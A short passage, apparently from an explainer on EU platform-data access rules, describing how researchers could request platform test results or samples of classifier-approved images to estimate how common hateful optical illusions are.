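A research team could apply for a platform's internal test results on hidden shapes, or for a random sample of images its classifiers allowed. If hateful illusions aren't too rare, the sample could give the first estimate of how common they are. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it would create serious security risks or reveal trade secrets, so the team might have to view the images on the platform's secure system.

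Article 40 also requires the largest platforms to let eligible researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, use data that is already public. It doesn't permit anyone to upload hateful test images to a live platform, where ordinary users could see them.
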